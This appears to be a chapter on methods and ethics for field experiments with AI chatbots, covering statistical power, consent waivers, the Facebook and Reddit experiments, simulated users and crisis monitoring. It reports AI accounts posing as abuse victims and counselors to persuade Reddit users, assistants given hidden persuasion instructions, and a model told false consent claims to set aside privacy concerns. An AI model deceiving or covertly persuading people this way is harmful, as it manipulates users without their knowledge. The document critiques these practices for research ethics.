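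These figures apply when researchers assign each person separately. If they assign whole classes to an AI tutor, they need more pupils, because classmates share a teacher and tend to have similar results. The number needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the class size and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With 25 pupils per class and ρ = 0.15, the factor is 4.6, so a study that would have needed 350 pupils needs about 1,600. Adding classes helps much more than adding pupils to the same classes.

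### Asking the same question several times beforehand

Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.034 with only 2,566 people, 1,154 in the hidden-instruction group and 1,412 in the comparison group. A simple difference between the groups' averages would have had a standard error of about 0.040, but they reported a standard error of 0.018.

They achieved this mainly by measuring each participant's opinion of basic income six times before the treatment. Most of the variation in the final answers came from differences that already existed, since people who liked the policy in July still liked it in September. By adjusting for the earlier answers, the researchers removed that variation and compared what was left. If the earlier measures explain a share R² of the variation in the outcome, the number of people needed falls to:

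N × (1 − R²)

The drop from 0.040 to 0.018 implies an R² of about 0.8. Without the adjustment, Velez and colleagues would have needed roughly 12,500 people for the same precision. Even with it, the smallest effect they could reliably detect was about 0.05 (2.8 × 0.018), which is larger than the effect they found.

Several measures are better than one because any single answer is partly random. Someone may choose "agree" one week and "strongly agree" the next without having changed her mind, and averaging cancels out much of this noise. Suppose any two of a person's answers have a correlation of 0.8. One earlier answer then explains 64% of the variation in the outcome, and the average of six explains 77%. To detect an effect of 0.034, a study needs 27,000 participants with no earlier measure, about 9,800 with one and 6,300 with six, so most of the reduction comes from the first measure.

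Surveying the same participants repeatedly is also much cheaper than recruiting more. At the $2 that Velez and colleagues paid for a weekly survey, surveying 4,423 people six times would cost about $53,000. An additional 10,000 participants could have cost $420,000 just for their conversations and the final survey.

The method works best for things that change slowly, such as political opinions, loneliness or test scores. It helps much less when the outcome has no earlier version, such as whether a student passes her first programming course or someone finds a job. For those outcomes, researchers have to rely mainly on recruiting more people.

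## Asking for consent, and when it may be waived

Researchers normally explain a study to people and ask whether they want to take part. This is called informed consent, and in a field study it can change the behavior researchers want to observe. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people who know someone is logging their conversations may talk to a chatbot differently from people using it for their own purposes. If they also know the chatbot may try to change their minds, they will probably be on guard.

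Some researchers have avoided this problem by telling participants nothing. Experiments on Facebook and Reddit show what can go wrong.

### The Facebook emotion experiment

For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their news feeds. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports the experiment, which tested whether people's moods spread to their friends online. Kramer worked at Facebook, Hancock was a professor at Cornell University, and Guillory was his graduate student.

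Software counted a post as positive if it contained at least one positive word, and as negative if it contained at least one negative word. For one group, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being hidden each time the user loaded the feed. For another group, the software hid negative posts in the same way. People could still find the hidden posts on their friends' own pages.

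Each experimental group had its own control group, which lost a similar share of posts at random. The groups needed separate controls because 46.8% of posts contained positive words and only 22.4% contained negative ones. A user who lost a tenth of the positive posts lost 4.68% of all posts, so the matching control user had to lose 4.68% too.

People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word and 0.4 more negative words per 1,000 words in their own updates. When the software hid negative posts, people used 0.7 fewer negative words and 0.6 more positive words per 1,000. None of these effects was larger than 0.02 standard deviations, and they were detectable only because about 155,000 people in each group posted that week.

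Kramer and colleagues did not ask anyone for permission. They wrote that all users had given informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened an account. Kashmir Hill reported in *Forbes* in 2014 that the policy did not mention research until four months after the experiment. Even a policy that mentioned research would not have told users what this experiment was for, or let them refuse it and keep their accounts.

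No university ethics board reviewed the risks either. Cornell's board decided it did not need to, because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes and Hancock had seen only the results, not data on individuals. But according to the paper's list of contributions, Hancock and Guillory had helped design the experiment. A university that considers only who handles the data can miss its researchers' role in deciding what is done to participants.

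Users learned of the experiment from the press more than two years later, and many were furious. Verma (2014), the editor-in chief of the journal that published it, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that asking for consent and letting people opt out are best practices in most cases. Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules on research, and those rules did not stop academics from using its data. Verma was still concerned that Facebook's practices might not have fully followed the principles of consent. The journal did not retract the paper.

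Some bioethicists defended the experiment. Michelle Meyer and five colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2014 that Facebook constantly changes its feed anyway, and that condemning a published experiment would lead companies to keep their experiments secret. That danger is real, but nobody knew beforehand that the effect would be tiny, and we can learn little from a tiny average about how a depressed user reacted to a week of gloomier posts. The paper's only stated condition for inclusion was that people viewed Facebook in English, so the experiment may have included teenagers.

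Researchers had little guidance at the time. Leslie (2022), in *Don't "research fast and break things"*, notes that none of the 66 chapters in a four-volume 2010 collection on computational social science was about ethics.

### AI accounts posing as people on Reddit

The Zurich researchers had the Facebook case as a precedent, and an ethics committee had told them its concerns. They ran their experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta". The forum's rules ban undisclosed AI comments.

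From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers used more than 30 accounts to post AI-written replies. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a summary that the team released without its names, describes how they did it. They randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions:

- The models saw only the post.
- The models also saw the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the author's last 100 posts and comments.
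- A model trained on earlier comments that had won deltas wrote the reply.

The software produced 16 possible replies to each post. A model picked the best one, and an account posted it, usually after about 15 minutes.

The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement, according to NBC Miami's *Researchers secretly infiltrated a popular Reddit forum with AI bots, causing outrage*. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, later analyzed 1,532 of the accounts' comments and found that 43% claimed a social or professional identity or a personal experience to gain authority.

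The researchers said they had checked every comment before posting it and had told the models not to lie about true events. In the comments that the forum's volunteer moderators had flagged, the researchers found nothing deceptive apart from "the potential ethical issue of impersonation itself". So a human reviewer will not stop a harmful practice that the whole team considers acceptable.

The researchers also lied in their instructions to the model that guessed users' traits. They wrote that the users had given informed consent, so the model should not worry about ethics or privacy. 404 Media published the text in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

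#### What the experiment found

The AI replies won a delta 18% of the time when the models had the author's traits as well as the post, 17% when they had only the post, and 9% when the replies came from the specially trained model. Human replies won a delta 3% of the time.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but analyzed only 478, because they dropped posts that were later deleted. They randomly assigned posts to the AI conditions, but the comparison between AI and human replies was not randomized. No one can tell how many deltas came from the arguments and how many from the invented experiences. Profiling people, the most intrusive part of the design, gained only about one percentage point over not profiling them, well within the margin of error.

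The team wrote that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. But a Reddit spokesperson said the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers revealed them, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

#### The complaint and the response

The researchers wrote to the moderators on March 17, 2025, after finishing the study. They apologized for breaking the rules but said the topic was important enough to justify it and that telling users about the AI would have made the study unfeasible. The moderators told the forum's users on April 26.

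They had also complained to the university, asking it to advise against publication, investigate how the study had been approved and commit to stronger oversight. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the university's first reply, which called the risks minimal and the findings too important to suppress. The university had given the lead researcher a formal warning.

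The researchers held that position for only a few days. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The researchers then apologized again, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data. The results are not secret, though, because Retraction Watch kept a copy of the summary and the moderators released the comments with Reddit's permission.

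The university also disclosed that its ethics committee had reviewed the study in April 2024, as one of four in a larger project, and had called it "exceptionally challenging". The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and fully comply with the platform's rules. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that this advice was not binding and that the researchers did not follow it. The committee has since said it will review such studies more strictly and contact online communities before experiments on them begin.

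According to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded*, the team also switched from the arguments the committee had approved, which were based on people's values, to personalized ones without seeking new approval.

The researchers had alternatives to secrecy, although their strongest defense was that it was the only way. People on a forum do behave differently from paid participants, but the researchers could have asked the moderators, who regularly help researchers, whether some members would agree to a period in which a few replies might come from AI. OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the same forum to test how persuasive its models were, without posting anything. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders among people who had all consented. They did not tell participants which of the two they were talking to. They also did not ask them to guess, because the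 question could have affected later conversations.

### When US rules allow researchers to skip consent

The main American rules on research with people are known as the Common Rule, or 45 CFR 46. An ethics board can waive consent, or let researchers leave out part of the information, if the study meets these conditions:

1. The risk is minimal, meaning no greater than the risks of daily life or of routine examinations and tests.
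2. The researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver.
3. If they use information that identifies people, they could not practicably do the study without it.
4. The waiver does not harm people's rights or welfare.
5. The researchers tell people more afterwards, whenever that is appropriate.

The Facebook experiment might have met the first condition. The second is harder to satisfy, because Facebook could have asked users for consent, as Meta later did for the 2020 deactivation experiments. Few people accept such invitations, which makes a study worse and more expensive. But a federal advisory committee has said that convenience, cost and speed alone should not determine what is practicable. The experiment clearly failed the last condition, since Facebook never told the users about it.

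The Reddit experiment took place under Swiss rules, but it would have had trouble meeting the American ones, which allow consent to be waived only if the study poses minimal risk. A fake trauma counselor answering someone who has been abused is hard to describe as minimal risk, even though strangers lie about themselves online every day.

#### The exemption for harmless interventions

Some studies are exempt from most of the Common Rule, including its detailed requirements for consent forms. One exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance. These must be brief, harmless and painless, and unlikely to have lasting ill effects. The researchers must also have no reason to expect that people will find the interventions offensive or embarrassing. Playing an online game is a typical example. Unless the data is anonymous or would be harmless if leaked, a board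 must check how the researchers protect it.

Researchers can use this exemption for a study that misleads participants about its purpose, but only if the participants agree beforehand to be misled. Participants need to know that they will be unaware of something or misled about it, but they don't need to know what the researchers are hiding.

Velez and colleagues got exemptions from the review boards at Yale and Columbia for their eight weeks of hidden persuasion. Participants consented at the start of the first survey. The researchers told them how long the study would last, what it paid, and that they might be exposed to persuasive information, but not what the subject was or that some assistants had hidden instructions.

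The ethics statement does not name the exemption that the boards applied. If it was the one for benign interventions, the decision was generous. Each hidden argument was only a sentence or two long, but eight weeks is a long time for an intervention that is supposed to be brief. The warning about persuasive information was also vaguer than a warning that researchers are holding something back. Another board could reasonably decide differently, so a team planning a similar study should ask its board early and be ready to apply for a waiver instead.

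#### Why companies can often skip all this

The Common Rule covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund. Many universities apply it to all their research, but a company that pays for its own experiments usually doesn't have to follow it. An AI company can therefore give half its users a friendlier chatbot and measure the effect on their loneliness without asking an ethics board. Maryland is an exception because its law applies the federal rules to all research on people, whoever pays for it.

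Academics who join a company's study should have their own institution's review board review it before it starts, even if they will see only summary results. Journals can also require this review. The journal that published the Facebook experiment had a policy of following the Common Rule, but it accepted the paper because the company had collected the data.

### What EU data protection law adds

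In the European Union, researchers also need a legal basis for using personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is separate from people's consent to be in a study. A public university can often use its legal task of doing research as that basis, even if it also asks people to consent to the experiment. If the legal basis is consent, people can withdraw it at any time, and the researchers must then stop using their data on that basis.

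The rules are stricter for data about politics, ethnicity, religion, health or sex life. Researchers need explicit consent or another specific ground, such as a research law with safeguards. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can fall under these rules even when they reveal such facts only indirectly. This matters for chatbot research because a model can guess someone's politics or illnesses from ordinary messages. An exception covers facts that people have clearly made public themselves, but a Reddit user who posts about football and taxes has not published the political label that a model infers from those posts.

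Researchers must also tell people who is using their data and why. If they get the data from another source, for example by collecting public posts, they can skip this notice when giving it would seriously damage the research. They must then protect people in other ways, such as by putting the information on a public page. This exception does not cover data that researchers collect directly from participants, so a team that builds its own assistant must say that it is recording conversations for research. It does not have to reveal which version of the assistant each person has.

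The GDPR can apply to researchers outside the EU if they monitor the behavior of people inside it, which is easy to do by accident on an international forum. Model suppliers have rules too. Jaidka and Ahmed point out that OpenAI's policies require that people be told when they are dealing with an automated system.

### Choosing how much to tell people

Most studies can use one of the following approaches, or a combination:

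| Approach | What people know beforehand | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | The purpose and all the conditions | Comparing openly different tools, such as an AI tutor and a textbook | People may behave differently |
| Agreement to be partly uninformed | That the researchers are holding something back | Comparing versions of one assistant | People may become suspicious or refuse |
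| Consent by a community | Leaders know the plan, and members know what the leaders tell them | Forums, schools and workplaces | Leaders can't speak for every member |
| Waiver with debriefing | Nothing | Low-risk changes that work only if nobody expects them | People can object only afterwards |

Researchers can sometimes disclose more than they expect without undermining the study. In their experiments on conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues did not hide that participants were talking to an AI, and they warned in the consent form that information in the study might not be accurate. The AI still changed people's beliefs. Everyone it had tried to convince of a conspiracy theory received a correction before leaving.

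When full disclosure would spoil the comparison, it is usually best to ask participants to agree to be partly uninformed. The consent form can include the sentence "We will not tell you everything about how your assistant works until the study ends." Everyone gets the same sentence, so any suspicion it causes should affect all groups about equally. Suspicion could still shrink the measured effect if it makes people harder to persuade. But most users of a commercial chatbot have heard that it might be biased, so some suspicion is realistic.

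Participants can ask a chatbot questions, which they can't do with a pamphlet or a film. If a participant asks whether the assistant has been told to promote a policy and it falsely says no, the researchers have lied to her, not just withheld a fact. In tests before the eight-week experiment, one of the two models kept its instructions confidential when asked. Researchers should decide in advance how the assistant will answer. For example, it could honestly say, "I'm part of a study, and I can't discuss my instructions."

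#### Asking a community

Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, says in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* that she would have required the moderators' permission for the Reddit study. She thinks the Zurich team should have treated them like a school's administration, which researchers ask first because its job is to protect the people there.

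Researchers should seek a community's permission in addition to individual consent, wherever the latter is possible. Moderators are volunteers whom most members never chose. An employer who approves a study of AI at work may want results that staff would rather not provide, and a worker may not feel free to refuse. But community leaders often know about risks that an ethics board would miss. The Reddit moderators could have told the researchers that people come to the forum to talk to other people. Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell, worried that members would stop trusting that they were talking to people. That loss of trust would affect everyone on the forum, including those who never received an AI reply.

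Researchers can face objections even when they only read a community's public posts. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a paper based on Reddit posts that its authors retracted after people in the community complained, although the researchers had ethical approval.

#### Debriefing people who were not told

Hurst would allow a study without consent if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is worth it. The researchers must then tell people about the study as soon as possible, explain why they didn't ask, and let them withdraw their data. This debriefing gives people some control over their data, but they can't undo having taken part.

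In persuasion studies, a debriefing also has to correct any false beliefs the study created, because revealing that the persuader was an AI doesn't tell people which answers were wrong. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes a quiz in which people and AI models tried to talk participants into right or wrong answers. At the end, the researchers revealed who the persuader had been and gave the correct answers to all questions except those about future events.

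Debriefing is easy in a single session and much harder after two months. In the eight-week experiment, 19% of participants did not answer the final survey. A team that debriefed people only on the survey's last page would miss about 270 of the 1,422 people who had the hidden instruction. Those who dropped out because the assistant annoyed them may most need an explanation. It is better to send the debriefing separately to everyone, including people who left early, and to keep their contact details until then.

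A useful debriefing is also specific. Someone who used an assistant for eight weeks can't remember every remark about money, so the researchers could use their records to show each participant the passages in which the assistant followed its hidden instruction. A debriefing on a forum can never be complete, because many people read replies without posting anything.

### Asking again during a long study

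Participants in a long study may forget what they agreed to. In the eight-week experiment, participants enrolled between June 22 and August 4, and the hidden persuasion continued until September 28, 14 weeks after the first of them gave consent. By then they had probably come to treat the assistant as an ordinary tool. Field studies aim for this, but it is also why reminding participants what they agreed to is useful.

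The study may also change, as it did when Velez and colleagues added economics news and conversation topics to their platform. Participants had already agreed that they might see persuasive information, and both features were harmless in themselves, but the change was meant to expose more people to the treatment.

Researchers should ask for consent again when a change would matter to someone deciding whether to stay in the study. Clear examples are extending the study, giving the assistant a memory of past chats, and collecting a new kind of data, such as full conversations after promising to record only their length. Fixing a bug doesn't require new consent. A model update may, depending on whether the new model behaves noticeably differently toward people. The ethics board should see important changes before participants do, a step the Zurich team skipped.

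Every request for consent gives participants a chance to leave. If researchers ask only the treatment group, more people may drop out of that group, and the two groups will no longer be comparable. Researchers should send everyone the same message at the same time, worded so that it doesn't reveal who is in which group. They could send a short monthly reminder that lists what they record, repeats that some details will stay hidden until the end of the study, and includes a link for leaving.

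Researchers can ask for consent less often if they describe likely changes at the start. For example, they can say that features and models may change during the study, but that the researchers will ask before reading any chat marked private. Agreeing to "any future changes" would not be informed consent, because participants would not know what they were agreeing to.

### Why economists avoid deception

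Experimental economists have an unwritten rule against lying to participants, and journals enforce it by refusing to publish studies that break it. Psychologists have no such rule, and often mislead people and explain the deception afterwards. Researchers on human-computer interaction also lie to participants fairly often, according to *The AI behind the curtain* (Collins, 2026).

Economists object to deception mainly because they think it ruins experiments. If a participant suspects that the instructions are false, she responds to her own theory of what is going on, which the researcher doesn't know. In Solomon Asch's studies, people judged the length of lines after hearing actors give wrong answers. Those who suspected a trick were less likely to go along with the group.

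Deception also harms other researchers, who need participants to believe them. Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008) tested this by deceiving some participants in one experiment, then telling them about the deception and inviting everyone to a second one. Being deceived affected who came back and, to a lesser extent, how they behaved. The harm is probably greater on a site like Prolific, where the same people take part in many studies.

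Collins describes several ways researchers have misled people about AI. Sometimes there was no AI, and participants saw advice that the researchers had written in advance. Buçinca and colleagues did this in 2021 to control how often the "AI" made mistakes. Other researchers told participants that a message came from a person or an AI regardless of who had written it.

Rastogi and colleagues (2022) used a real model but told people that it was 85% accurate. That figure was true only of a few training examples that the researchers had picked. The model was right 70.8% of the time over the whole training set, and 58.3% of the time in the test itself, where the researchers had reversed some answers. They wanted to study whether people rely too much on a first impression, but the lie changed what the experiment measured. As Collins argues, participants had good reason to trust the AI, since the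 researchers had just shown them that it was accurate.

Researchers have less excuse for using a fake AI now that a working one is cheap. *A taxonomy of AI experiments* (Alekseev and Strobel, 2026) recommends label-only experiments, which use no working AI, mainly for situations that researchers can't create, such as ethical dilemmas. Even then, researchers can openly ask participants to imagine the AI. Researchers who use a real commercial system give up some control over its mistakes, but in field studies they usually want to study those mistakes anyway.

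Concealment is harder to avoid, because researchers who want to know what a secretly biased chatbot does can't announce the bias. Most economists treat leaving something out as less serious than stating something false, and this distinction is sensible for field studies of AI too. Velez and colleagues mostly avoided stating anything false, since they warned people about persuasion and gave them a real assistant. The Zurich team went well beyond omission when it invented trauma survivors.

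### Do people object to experiments or to what is in them?

Researchers who expect an outcry may avoid experiments altogether. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) tested what people object to by asking 5,873 of them about made-up scenarios. In one, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety steps and prints the steps either on their badges or on wall posters. People mostly accepted either policy when the director introduced it everywhere, but more objected when he tried both at random to see which worked better. They found the same pattern in areas from health care to self-driving cars, including among people with more education.

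Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn disagreed in *Critical Condition* (2020). They asked people about companies' policies and about experiments that tested those policies. When people found all the policies acceptable, they accepted the experiment too, even if it involved deception or unequal treatment. When they found one policy unacceptable, they rated the experiment no worse than that policy. On this view, people hated the Facebook experiment because they don't want Facebook to hide their friends' happy posts, and they would have hated it just as much if Facebook had done this to every user.

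They also argued that Meyer and colleagues' result could come from averaging. Suppose two people rate policies from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), and each judges an experiment by the policy they like less:

| | Policy A | Policy B | Experiment with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 |

The experiment's average is much lower than either policy's, even though neither person dislikes experiments as such. Meyer and colleagues had usually shown each person only one version of a scenario, so they could not fully rule out this possibility.

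Heck, Chabris, Watts and Meyer tested in 2020 whether people object to experiments as such. They had the same 1,955 people rate two policies and an experiment comparing them. Many disapproved of an experiment even when they approved of both policies in it, so some people do object to experiments as such, at least in hypothetical scenarios. But this doesn't mean that most public anger at real experiments has that cause. In the Facebook and Reddit experiments, people had good reasons to object to the treatment itself.

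The Reddit moderators seem to have had both objections. They wrote that people don't come to the forum "to discuss their views with AI or to be experimented upon".

Before a study starts, a research team can find out whether people object to one of its conditions or to the experiment itself. The team can describe each condition to a few hundred people like the future participants and ask how acceptable it would be for a company to give that condition to everyone. The same people can then rate the experiment. If they reject one of the conditions, the team should change it or ask participants to agree to it explicitly, because random assignment won't make it acceptable. If they accept all the conditions and dislike only the experiment, it may help to explain that nobody yet knows which condition is better, and that companies often choose one without finding out.

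## Protecting participants and their conversations

Researchers can't review a chatbot's conversations with participants in advance, as they could a film, so a consent form can only describe them in general terms. Participants can't foresee them either. In an eight-week study, someone may sign up to plan meals and start writing about her divorce in week five.

A chatbot may behave differently when a participant talks about emotional problems. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes conversations of up to 15 turns in which GPT-5 played the user and Qwen 3 32B was the assistant. The researchers used the assistant's internal activity to measure how close it stayed to its usual character. It stayed close when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted away when the user talked about emotional problems or AI self-awareness.

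Emergencies can arise even in a study that an ethics board has cleared. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) reports on a trial of Sona, a wellness chatbot, which a board had exempted as a benign intervention. In the trial's second phase, 172 of 650 participants (26.5%) triggered at least one suicide-risk alert within 30 days. The researchers had recruited people with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, so the rate would probably be lower among ordinary users, but researchers running a study with thousands of participants should still expect some alerts.

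### Replace, refine, reduce

In 1959, Russell and Burch proposed that scientists replace animal experiments with other methods where possible, refine experiments to cause less harm, and reduce the number of animals they use. *Bit by Bit* adapts these principles to research on people and applies them to the Facebook emotion experiment. Researchers could have replaced the experiment with a natural one. Coviello and colleagues (2014) studied how moods spread without changing anyone's feed, by using the fact that people post gloomier updates on rainy days. Facebook could have refined its experiment by moving emotional posts up the feed instead of hiding them, so that users would be less likely to miss important news. It could also have reduced the number of participants by comparing changes in each user's posts instead of their final level. This halved the variance in similar online experiments,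 so Facebook might have needed 350,000 fewer people.

Suppose researchers suspect that a flattering chatbot makes people worse at handling disagreements. If a company happened to make its chatbot less flattering in some countries before others, they could replace the experiment with a comparison between those countries. Or they could refine the experiment by comparing the ordinary chatbot with a less flattering version, so that nobody gets a worse chatbot than the one they already use. They would not learn from this what more flattery would do.

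They could also put fewer people in the risky condition. The precision of a comparison depends on:

1 / (people in treatment group) + 1 / (people in control group)

Two groups of 175 therefore give about as precise an estimate as a treatment group of 120 and a control group of 323. The second design exposes 55 fewer people to the risk but needs 93 more participants overall.

An experiment can also be too small to answer its question, in which case it has exposed people to risk for nothing. Small groups are likely to miss rare harms too. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 1,000, a group of 120 has an 89% chance of containing no such case.

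### Simulated users

Another possible replacement is a simulated user, a language model instructed to act like a person. Researchers can run thousands of conversations between it and a chatbot that encourages delusions, without harming anyone.

Simulated users tend to be easier for chatbots to deal with than real ones. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, gave seven simulated users the same tasks as the users in 1,000 real conversations. The real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2, playing a character suited to each task, wrote 2,102. Simulated users also tended to praise the chatbot more, express more joy and reveal more about themselves. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes the result as an "easy mode" for the systems being tested. A chatbot that does well with simulated users may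 still fail with an annoyed person who leaves out many of the facts.

Some simulators imitate real users better than others. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared how real and simulated users reply after a chatbot challenges or endorses their opinion. Real users pushed back 20.5% of the time after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. One simulator based on a GPT model pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Three other simulators behaved much more like real users, so researchers need to test the one they plan to use.

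Long studies are harder to simulate. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) reports that simulators don't reproduce declining willingness in the particular people who lose interest. In a field study, these are often the people who drop out. Simulated users also drift out of character. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that models can drift significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, while participants in the eight-week persuasion experiment averaged 65 conversations each. Extra training helps somewhat. *Point of Order* (2025) reports that in simulated civic debates it cut average drift, on a measure of how recognizable each speaker remained, from 0.128 to 0.080.

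Mitchell and colleagues add that models given a demographic profile may act out stereotypes, and that simulations can't reveal risks that are absent from the models' training data. People who invent test users can miss risks too. *Safety and User Experience* (2025) reports a two-week trial of a version of Woebot, a mental health chatbot, that used generative AI. Before the trial, testers played 42 invented people and found no broken rules. During the trial, Woebot told a participant who felt hungover that this "can mean having a good time and creating memories". The reply broke no rules because nobody had thought to write one for that situation.

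Simulated users are most useful for finding faults in a chatbot before anyone uses it. They are a poor way to measure its effect on people, because they can generate reports of feeling lonelier but have no social lives that could change.

Replaying real people's messages, as in the eight-week persuasion experiment, is more realistic than simulating them. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) first simulated whole conversations, but these differed too much from those of its participants. It then replayed participants' real messages to test how the assistant responded. This method can test the assistant's next reply but not a whole conversation, because a person who got a different answer would have written something different back.

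### Screening and alerts

Trials of therapy chatbots have some of the most developed safeguards because their researchers expect emergencies. C4TBH's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, a summary from the researchers' own center, describes one of the best-known trials. The trial tested Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), 106 people used Therabot and the rest were on a waiting list.

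The first safeguard is screening. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and found that five excluded people because of suicidal thoughts. One of the five, the Therabot trial, also excluded people with mania or psychosis. Exclusion protects people from an untested system, but the study then provides little evidence about the people most at risk, who can still use a commercial chatbot.

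Screening at the start also misses people who get worse later. In Sona's second phase, 133 people reported thoughts of death or self-harm in the first questionnaire. Another 39 triggered an alert in a later conversation or questionnaire.

Researchers therefore need a person or a program to monitor the conversations. Velez and colleagues built instant alerts for unsafe exchanges into their platform, even though they were studying politics. In the Sona trial, Claude Opus 4.7 read each conversation after it ended. On a separate set of test dialogues, it flagged all 58 with active suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged 2 of 309 with no warning signs. At that error rate, the roughly 200,000 conversations in the persuasion experiment would have produced about 1,300 false alarms, or more than 20 a day. The real number should be lower, because chats about recipes are probably easier to judge than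 the test dialogues. Researchers still need enough staff to check every alert.

### The person who responds

Sona's counselors first tried to contact people an average of 11.5 minutes after an alert, but they reached only 73 of the 172. In the first phase, when they relied mainly on phone calls, they had reached 25 of 81, so adding text messages may have helped. They worked around the clock on weekdays only, and 8 of the 50 alerts from conversations came at the weekend.

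One participant did not respond to calls, emails or texts after the first alert. A month later, the participant answered a text and described a concrete suicide plan. The counselor contacted the county crisis service, and police visited. The participant denied intending to act and received information about local help. Researchers running a remote study need to find out at enrollment where participants are and whom to call.

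Many alerts turn out to be less serious than they first seem. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a pilot in which 8% of participants triggered an alert. Staff reviewed every case within two hours and did not need to contact anyone.

Researchers also have to decide whether the chatbot should keep talking during a crisis. In *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*, Hepburn reports that Therabot flashes a button that connects the user to emergency services or a crisis line, a staff member calls or texts, and the conversation continues. Nicholas Jacobson, who led Therabot's development, told her he would rather people kept using something they were already willing to use. Another chatbot, Clare R, locks the user out and directs them to crisis services. Jacobson's approach makes sense if a person is also calling, but if nobody is on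 duty, it leaves someone in crisis alone with an experimental model.

During the Therabot trial, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies such as medical advice. Participants who used Therabot sent an average of 260 messages, or about 26,000 in total. If each message got one reply, staff corrected about one reply in 2,000. Clinicians supervised all of Therabot's replies, but Olisaeloka and colleagues doubt that this is possible on a large scale. Staff also corrected replies only after participants had seen them. Woebot's software checked each reply before showing it, and did not send messages with signs of danger to the model. This approach is safer, but it makes the chatbot less like the ones people use at home.

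Researchers disagree about whether these incidents count as adverse events, the medical term for harm or other unwanted occurrences during a trial. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* states that the Therabot trial had none, while Olisaeloka and colleagues count the inappropriate medical advice as one. None of the 21 studies they reviewed defined the term for a chatbot, and only two reported formally monitoring adverse events. A research team should write down its definition before the study starts, and count dangerous replies separately from crises that participants would have had anyway.

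### Stopping, outside oversight and the end of the study

A study needs one rule for when to take a single participant off the chatbot and another for when to stop a whole condition. The Woebot trial had written guidelines for stopping if it caused a serious safety event, but it caused none. One such event can justify a pause. For gradual harms, such as rising loneliness, researchers have to compare the groups during the study, and each comparison adds to the chance of a false alarm. If they test five times at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. To keep that chance low, they can plan a few checks in advance and use a stricter threshold at each.

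The researchers shouldn't decide alone whether to stop a study, since they want to finish it and may have to stay unaware of who is in which group. Large drug trials use an independent monitoring board, usually with doctors and a statistician from outside the team. The board sees the results by group during the trial and recommends whether to continue, change or stop it. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* also argues for continuous, independent oversight of mental health chatbots. A small study of a writing assistant hardly needs a full board, but it could appoint an outside clinician and a statistician, with written authority to stop it, at little cost.

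Participants may also need support when the study ends, especially if they rely on the chatbot. Therabot's users kept access for another four weeks without daily reminders, which is gentler than a sudden cutoff. Researchers can announce the end date early, let people download their chats, and keep a contact line open for several weeks. Anyone with an unresolved alert should get a referral before losing access.

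### When stepping in changes the result

A call from a counselor may help a participant, and then the study no longer measures the chatbot alone. Therabot users' symptoms of depression fell by about 51%. Staff stepped in 28 times, so they contacted at most 28 of the 106 users, and that contact probably can't explain most of the improvement. But knowing that clinicians are watching could affect every participant. One Sona participant said the call made them respect the app more because it showed that someone was monitoring what they told it.

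Drug trials have the same problem when a patient gets worse and needs another medicine, known as rescue treatment. International guidelines ask researchers to decide in advance how they will handle such events. Three of the options work for chatbots:

- **Keep everyone in the analysis, whatever help they got.** This measures the effect of the chatbot together with its safety team.
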